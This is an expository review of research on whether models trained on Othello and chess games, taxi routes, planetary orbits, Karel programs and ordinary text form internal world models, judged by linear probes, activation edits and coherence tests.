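The failure of linear probes seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes being suspicious of the result. Gradient descent against a flexible probe is powerful enough to push a model far from its normal operation. Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. The model was representing each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whatever its colour.

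A short calculation shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the activations contain m and t as separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them:

s = am + bt + c

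For a black disc, (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the two scores add up to 2c. For a white disc, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the two scores also add up to 2c. So no choice of weights can make every black disc score higher than every white one. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t to recover the colour, and Nanda speculates that the original nonlinear probe did this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the same model. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". It never exceeded 75.0% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", though the nonlinear probe reached 98.7% with those labels. To change a square on the model's internal board, they added the probe's direction for the new state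 to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the gradient method. Adding one fixed vector gives an experimenter much less room to force a result than gradient descent does, so its success makes the original finding more credible.

The relative coding is also simpler for this task. If every disc on a board changes colour and the other player is to move, the same moves are legal, so a model that labels discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use the same computation for both players. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A failed probe may show only that the researcher tested for the wrong property. Researchers might also try different labels until one works, but the steering result makes that an unlikely explanation for the probe's success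 here.

Nanda and colleagues also partly explained how the model builds the board. A person would update the position move by move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and has to process the whole list of moves in parallel. In the first layer, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) copy forward which squares players have used. After this step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. That method should fail when a player misses a turn, because the list doesn't show missed turns. This may explain why Garg found that the model's top choice was legal less often after a missed turn (98.67% of positions) than across all positions (99.94%).

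The board explains only part of what the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are still empty. Editing the board in these late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler methods.

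### How much does the move list give away?

Whether an accuracy of 75% is a partial success depends on how well a much simpler method would do. Garg calculated floors for the same model from three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The last two columns show how much of the headroom above the floor each linear probe recovers.

| What the description includes | Floor | Black/white probe (accuracy 0.745) | Mine/theirs probe (accuracy 0.986) |
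|---|---|---|---|
| The move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 33% | 96% |
| Also whether any of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and the distance to the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 96% |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 (0.81 for mine/theirs) | −30% | 92% |

The most detailed description amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. It gets 80% of all squares right, but only about 64% of occupied squares. The linear black/white probe does worse than this description, so its score is no evidence of an internal board. The mine/theirs probe does much better, and since the description lacks only the flips, the activations must contain their effects. Garg's main text rounds this probe's score to 0.99, which would give a share of about 95%; the 92% comes from the more precise figures in the appendix. The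 ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe had an accuracy of 0.89, which is only 45% of the headroom above the most detailed floor. This probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg trained the probes on far fewer positions than the original studies did. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be roughly 90% of the headroom if the same floor applied. Garg acknowledges that a description that used rules of thumb to guess at flips would raise the floor. But even with a floor of 0.95, the mine/theirs probe would recover about 72% of the headroom.

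### The same board under different names

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the model holds anything more organised than a list of facts about squares. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one vector for each square, r, and one for each state, f, and scores every combination:

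score(square, state) = rᵀ B f

The matrix B is computed from the activations and records which square is in which state. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with just over half as many parameters. When Lee and colleagues plotted the vectors for the squares, the arrangement showed the board's rows and columns. Edits based on the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. This result somewhat overstates how well the edits work, because Lee and colleagues searched for the best edit strengths separately for each test position.

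An experiment by Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, is more relevant to the argument about form. They trained one model on ordinary Othello and on a copy with the names of the squares shuffled, so the two sets of records describe the same game but look completely different as text. At first the probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After a rotation to line them up, the similarity was 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. They then ran the model on ordinary games and found that a single rotation of its activations, at almost any layer, made it predict the corresponding moves in the shuffled version nearly perfectly.

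They also trained models on pairs of games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the model's internal board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game, even when one game removed trapped discs and the other flipped them. The internal board therefore does not depend on one set of tokens, or entirely on one set of rules.

### Chess, and the strength of the players

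Li and colleagues' model trained on championship games had a less accurate internal board than their model trained on random synthetic games, so internal boards might appear only with huge synthetic datasets. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this on 16 million chess games played by people online. The model was trained on the games one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger of two versions, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Memorised games cannot explain this, since all 100 games that Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

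A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in coding pieces as "mine" or "yours". The accuracy alone is less impressive than it would be in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour and the game record names the square each piece moves to. Simply listing the last piece to move to each square would probably get much of the board right.

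The editing experiment is better evidence. Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit was not perfectly precise, because removing one pawn also made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that the decoded board had no causal role in most of their own chess models. But they read the board from the last layer, and in Karvonen's smaller model, edits at the last layer succeeded half as often as edits at the best layer.

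People's games also contain information that random games lack, such as how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on an untrained network. The ratings do not appear in the text, so the model had to infer skill from the moves. Doing so should help it predict the next move, because strong and weak players continue the same position differently.

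Karvonen then computed a difference-in-means vector from 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and added it to the model's activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector lowered the win rate to 11.9%. A likely explanation is that after 20 random moves the model predicts the moves of bad players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The added vector seems to have changed which kind of player the model was imitating rather than its knowledge of chess.

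### Does the model also represent the rules?

A model of a game should include the allowed changes to the board as well as its current state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for this in Othello-GPT. They had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal from start to finish, or about one illegal move in every 500. This is a harder test than the one Li and colleagues used to get their 0.01% error rate, which counted only the model's top choice.

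They then replaced a legal move in a game with an illegal one and examined the activations at that point. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

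The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. The model gives almost no probability to illegal moves, so a probe could detect them from the improbability of the last move, without any representation of the rules. Improbability alone would not reveal which rule a move broke, so the 78% is more informative. Cao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and found that unusually small movements tended to mark illegal moves. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They make no causal claims, and the study does not show that the model uses these directions when it chooses a move.

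### Why Othello is a favourable case

The no-world-model claim, that training on sequences of symbols can produce only statistics about which symbols go together, is false for these games. Othello-GPT learned only from strings of tokens, yet its activations track the state of the board, which the strings never depict. Simple features of the strings do not account for this, and changing the board state encoded in the activations changes the model's moves in the way the rules require. The result does not affect the definitional claim, because nothing connects the model's board to actual discs on a table.

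How far the finding extends to language is much less clear, because nearly everything about Othello favors learning an internal board. The moves determine the board completely, while a text leaves out most of the situation it describes. The legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so an accurate board helps with every prediction. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions in the model's activations. A model with one small task can spare a quarter of its dimensions, but a language model has a vast number of things to predict. Nanda guesses that a language model will build such a picture of the world only where it improves predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses, and will rely elsewhere on shortcuts that need less.

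The training data were also favourable. Random play covers the possible positions far more evenly than people's games do, and 20 million games is a lot for a board with 64 squares. Even within Othello, Li and colleagues got worse results with less suitable data. Nonlinear probes on the model trained on championship games got 9.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, over five times the error rate for the model trained on random games.

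## Is the internal board a real model of the game or a set of shortcuts?

When researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal board, its moves change as the rules require. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the model has learned the game. It might rely on many local rules of thumb, each based on a shallow correlation, that give the right board in the positions researchers happened to test and the wrong one elsewhere. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the extreme version of this view to "Blockhead", a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which appears intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Othello-GPT cannot be a Blockhead, since it makes legal moves in games it never saw in training, so the rules of thumb are the more serious possibility.

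### A bag of heuristics

jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, tried to work out how the model turns a list of moves into a board. (The first two names are pseudonyms. Karvonen, who trained the chess model, was a co-author.) In the first two layers they found a rule that amounts to this: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The reasoning behind it would be that the disc on A4 has trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the rule also applies when the move on A4 trapped discs in some other direction and left B4 or C4 alone. In such cases the early layers get those squares wrong and later layers correct them. Across many games, the decoded state of a square often swung back and forth between layers before settling, which is what one would expect if the model adds up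 many unreliable rules.

They also studied how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of opposing discs. From a corner, the line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs, which makes 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036. The model has 610 neurons that each detect patterns for one particular move almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75.2% of all patterns at this standard, and 90.6% at a slightly looser one. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron has much effect.

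Their "best guess" was that the model's algorithm is "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that it had also learned a more compact one. The rule about A4 supports this guess better than the 1,036 patterns do. The A4 rule is a shortcut because it is sometimes wrong, but the patterns cover every combination of square, direction and line length, so together they are the rule for legal moves, written out case by case. A neuron can detect a pattern of "mine" and "theirs" only if the model has already computed whose discs are whose. The analysis therefore concerns how the model builds and uses its board, and gives no reason to doubt that it has one.

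Commenters on the post questioned whether "heuristics" and "algorithm" are opposites. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like many unrelated rules if they ran all at once, as they do in a transformer. Another noted that once the model has worked out the board after one move, too few layers remain for it to use that board to work out later ones. Rough guesses followed by corrections may be close to the best that a transformer of this size can do. Some trained networks, however, do more than apply rules of thumb. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela represents good future moves and that its choice depends on them in some positions, although Leela is given the board and does not have to infer it.

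The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a less favourable view. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she reports that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear-probe result, and she accepts that the model uses its encoded board. But she compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles. She argues that a proper world model should also be abstract and easy to use for new questions, and that a collection of rules about particular squares could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

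### What a coherent model would have to do

Whether shortcuts matter depends on whether they ever give the wrong answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, offer a way to check this in any world that has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let q(s) be the state that a history s leads to, W(q) the set of legal continuations from state q, and M(s) the set of continuations the model allows after s. The model has recovered the world if

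M(s) = W(q(s)) for every legal history s.

This gives a usable definition of a coherent world model. If two histories lead to the same state, the model must allow the same continuations after both, however different the histories look. It must also allow different continuations after histories that lead to different states, wherever the rules do. The definition doesn't restrict how the model does this, so even a bag of heuristics could qualify.

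A continuation here means a whole sequence of moves. Checking one move at a time can be misleading. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is a legal choice until it is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-move predictions has recovered the world, but nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee that it has recovered any of it.

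They therefore built two tests. For the compression test, they pick two histories that lead to the same state, have the model generate 30 continuations of one, and check whether it gives every move in those continuations a probability of at least 1% when they follow the other history. A single exception counts as a failure. For the distinction test, they pick histories that lead to different states and look at the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the model produces that are real.

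### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated a route for each ride as a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. For the detour test in the last column below, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 10% of the time, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

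| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest in traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But with detours at 1% of turns, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. A probe could usually read the current location from the model, but the model could not return to a valid route from places that a shortest route would never visit.

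They also drew the map that each model's routes implied, keeping the real intersections and adding a false street only when a route could not be followed without one. The maps included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the models' errors, which produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

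The map that illustrates this in the main text comes from the random-walk model, which handled detours almost perfectly. An impossible map and a failure under detours are therefore less closely linked than short accounts of the study suggest. The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is also less damning than it looks. The model scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues checked continuations of a single turn. If continuations are 50 turns long, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and a model that contradicted itself only once in 2,000 turns would still fail about half the time. This defense does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes, because they failed when given detours.

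### Othello-GPT passes

The results most relevant to the internal board are in an appendix to the same study. The Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of its moves with random legal ones, it still completed 99% of games without an illegal move. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and completed only 1% of games in the same test.

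This is the best available answer to the charge that Othello-GPT has only a bag of heuristics. Whatever local rules it uses, they together produce an almost fully coherent board. The compression test was limited to boards that came up at least twice in 1,000 random games, and these must be mostly openings. However, the detour test covers whole games and supports the same conclusion.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data teach a model more structure than real data, but their synthetic model also trained on over a hundred times as many games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on varying amounts of the same data. Their GPT-2 made illegal moves 5.6% of the time after training on about 130,000 championship games, and 13.6% after training on 200,000 synthetic ones. Each version was tested on new games of the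 same kind it had trained on, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of games explains much of the difference Vafa and colleagues found.

With the full synthetic dataset, all seven of Yuan and Søgaard's models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard connect this increase to the difficulty of long-term planning, but that explanation is unconvincing because making a legal move does not require a plan.

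They mainly argue that different models learn the same board. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the results were, which avoids training a probe on board labels. Cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, though they call it stronger, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games they made illegal moves roughly a quarter to a third of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate board. Two models could also look similar because both track something simpler, such as the number of moves played. The figures also need a baseline like Chawla and colleagues' comparison with random directions, since fitting a map can by itself make unrelated directions look similar.

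### Teaching the model a new task

A scientist who has a good theory can apply it to a new problem after seeing only a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test, the inductive-bias probe. (A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way and not another when the data allow both.) For a world with separate states, it works like this:

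1. Choose the state that the model is supposed to have learned, such as the Othello board.
2. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all histories leading to the same state share a label.
3. Train a copy of the model further on 100 labelled histories, then have it predict labels for new ones.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.
5. Measure how often two histories that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and how often two that lead to different states get different predictions.

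In the simplest world tested, a marker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right" both leave it in the second position. If a model has learned to track positions and is given a label for one of these sequences, it should predict the same label for the other. Scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

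| Model | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Line: transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line: transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line: LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello: transformer, not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello: transformer, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The LSTM, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a summary forward, did much better on the line than the transformer. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not help the transformer treat matching boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, partly because it tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. It scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs whose legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models often recover only "enough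 of" the board to work out the legal next moves.

However, a model that kept only the next legal moves could not pass the distinction test, which Othello-GPT passed. The two studies used different transformers, but both learned from random Othello games. The model probably represents the full board and uses it to continue a game, but does not readily draw on it when it has to learn arbitrary labels from 100 examples. The transfer results in the 2025 study support this, because pretraining helped a great deal on more natural questions about the board. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. The Othello version of the probe was also narrow, since it used 210 orderings of one set of ten opening moves.

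The most widely applicable result is about planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

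One objection is that the simulated planets were too light to affect one another or noticeably move their sun, so a planet's mass made almost no difference to the positions the model had to predict. Vafa and colleagues tried to address this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but that model did no better. A second objection is that predicting orbits doesn't require knowing the forces. Kepler accurately described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that had learned Kepler's laws would have a real, if limited, model of the solar system.

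In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading assistants of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. Their estimates of the remaining forces were mostly poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so a model that fails this test may have learned the law but not applied it.

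### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity used a more aggressive test on 24 chess models. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. To find exceptions, they had a program play white against the model. On each turn, the program chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each model played 1,000 games from different openings, and the program succeeded in a game if the model made an illegal move.

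None of the models was sound. The attacker drew an illegal move from a model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, and even an opponent that moved at random did so in 67% of games. A model trained on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess failed much less often, at about 39% and 11%. But when Balogh and Jelasity started each game with 60 random moves, those figures rose to 86% and 50%. The Lichess model seems to have done well mainly by staying in familiar positions, much as the taxi models did.

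A model can contain an accurate board and still make illegal moves. In one attack on the Lichess model, about four-fifths of its illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded from its activations. The probe read the last layer, so this result doesn't show whether the model used the board in earlier layers.

### Two sets of rules in one model

If Othello-GPT's heuristics were independent, we might expect a model that learned two versions of the game to need a separate set for each. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on an equal mix of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line. The same opening moves can be legal in both games but leave different boards, so the model then has to allow for both.

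As with Chawla and colleagues' other pairs of games, the model largely shared one board representation, with differences mainly on the squares where the games were likely to differ. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers determined which rules applied. Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on openings that fitted both games, measuring how the model divided probability between moves that were legal in only one. Ordinary Othello's moves normally got 48% of this probability. Steering the circuit raised their share to 68% in one direction and cut it to 1% in the other, while steering a comparison component had no effect. A shared board with a circuit that selects the rules is much more organised than "independent heuristics" suggests. This result only partly answers Mitchell's point about the ten-by-ten board, because the model had trained on both games and did not have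 to adapt to a new one.

A model trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant that removes trapped discs did not track both boards when a game fit both sets of rules. In variant games that still looked like ordinary Othello after 12 moves, probes were right on 99% of squares for the ordinary board but only 67% for the variant's. Very few random games of the variant look like ordinary Othello for that long, so tracking the variant's board in them would barely have helped the model predict its training data. The model seems to track a state only as far as doing so helped with that prediction.

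### How much should failures count?

An internal model can be partial and still count as a model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) shows where the planets will be next month, and a simulator shows what would happen if the sun were heavier. The orbit transformer could be good at predicting where planets will be, like an orrery, but useless for working out what would happen if the sun were heavier. The chess models' internal boards, which are accurate in most positions, are also partial models. This is enough to refute the claim that such models represent nothing of the world behind their data, but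 not to justify relying on them in unusual situations.

Mitchell thinks people probably use heuristics too, combined with abstract models, and that limited memory and energy push them towards abstraction, a pressure that large networks don't face. The comparison with people is a fair answer to the heuristics analysis, because a person's knowledge of Othello might look just as untidy at the level of neurons. But it doesn't account for the taxi models' failures, since a driver who knows Manhattan can take a wrong turn and still reach the destination.

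## What do models trained on ordinary text or code represent about the world?

Unlike a game record, ordinary text mixes fact with fiction and mistakes. It also states many facts explicitly. A model can learn directly from text that Lyon is in France, so finding that fact inside the model would not be surprising. It would be more interesting to find that the model had organised such facts into something like a map, a timeline or a running record of events in a story, and that it used that structure.

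### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to recover locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models names such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", saved the activations at the last token, and trained linear regression probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from them. Their six datasets each held roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. For places around the world, the largest model's probe reached 0.91. Probes with a hidden layer did barely better, which suggests that the information is available in linear form.

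Garg later calculated how much of this can be predicted from the spelling of the names alone. The floor in the table comes from counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name, without a language model.

| Target | Spelling floor | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom recovered (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
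| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

Spelling predicts location well partly because some names contain the location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". But the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom for world and US places, so the models must supply a good deal of information that the names do not. For New York, however, the 70B model's score falls within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's score falls below that range. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that a larger model may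 simply make better use of borough names and numbers.

### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves noted that a probe could predict locations even if the model had no internal map. Suppose a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A regression could weight each feature by that country's coordinates, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The coordinates would then come from the probe's training labels.

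In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared a probe on Llama-2-7B with a predictor that uses only a place's country and guesses the average position of that country's places. The predictor got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while the probe got 0.88 for both. A high score on world places therefore doesn't require any information about where places are within a country. Within countries, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. For historical figures, the century alone is enough for an almost perfect score, and the probe could barely order people within a century.

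Barenholtz also replaced the language model with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words each word tends to appear near, so no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which differ for places that share a name, gave 0.79 for each coordinate, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama's median error was still much smaller, at 758 km against 2,448 km. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish an internal map from word associations.

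That conclusion seems right, but the within-country correlations probably understate what the model contains. Ordering places correctly within a country does little to reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world, so training does little to teach the probe that order. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. The same 7B model scored 0.80 on the US places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, which Barenholtz did not analyse. This also suggests that the model represents where places are within a country. The US probe could be relying on states, as a world probe could rely on countries. But leaving a whole state out of the probe's training raised its error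 by about a third, whereas leaving out a whole country more than doubled it.

There is less evidence that models use this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with text saying that a work "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade it predicted. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a test of location by Chen and colleagues on two models with no training on human ratings. Pushing a city's activations away from its correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, but pushing them closer did not help. Making answers worse is weaker evidence than changing them to a specific new answer, as the Othello edits did. A more convincing experiment would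 move Tokyo's activations to the coordinates of Paris and check whether the model named France as its country.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects the output, but this experiment does not test whether the model represents where the bridge is.

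### What a program does

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, came closest to running Bender and Koller's Java test. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their version had five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids with their resulting grids, followed by the program. A transformer with 350 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to predict the next token of these texts. It never saw the grids between the start and the finish. After training, it was given sets of five new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of the time it wrote a program that worked for all five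 pairs.

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands written so far to find the robot's state. They trained probes to predict three facts about that state from the model's activations: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

A probe might be able to do this even if the activations contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands, because it could learn what the commands do from its own training labels. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and changed the meanings of the commands. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations contained only that information, the new meanings should have been as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones. The scores below combine accuracy on the three facts.

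| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes were more accurate under the true meanings every time, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents what the programs do. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Under the true meanings, the two marker commands do not affect any of the three facts, but after the full reassignment every command turns or moves the robot. This makes the reassigned states harder to work out from a list of commands, which would widen the gap whatever the model had learned. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the gap is then 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the most flexible one. But this comparison may understate what the model has learned, because a probe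 could often convert the robot's true state into its mirror image. The finishing grids may also leak information, because they show where the robot ends up under the true meanings, which could help a probe guess the states just before that.

The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that the model tracks the robot. It does not show that the model uses this information, because Jin and Rinard's intervention changed the labels and not the activations. They did find that probe scores rose together with the share of correct programs in the second half of training, which hints that the model might use it.

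The training texts included five input-output examples for every program. Bender and Koller's test withheld such examples, so the result does not affect their claim about that test. The result does count against the condition they attached to their concession about unit tests, that someone must first equip the learner to recognise them. Nobody did this for the transformer, which learned to use the examples from next-token prediction alone. Its task was easier than it would be for a model trained on GitHub, because the examples always came in the same format and directly before the program.

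### Colour and spatial terms

Researchers have also looked for perceptual structure, such as the relations between colours, in language models. According to Jin and Rinard, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that a language model's representations of colour terms had a geometry similar to that of CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. Patel and Pavlick (2022) studied colour and spatial terms in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this work as evidence about representations, but Jin and Rinard class it as a test of models' outward behaviour, which would make it only indirect evidence of what models represent internally.

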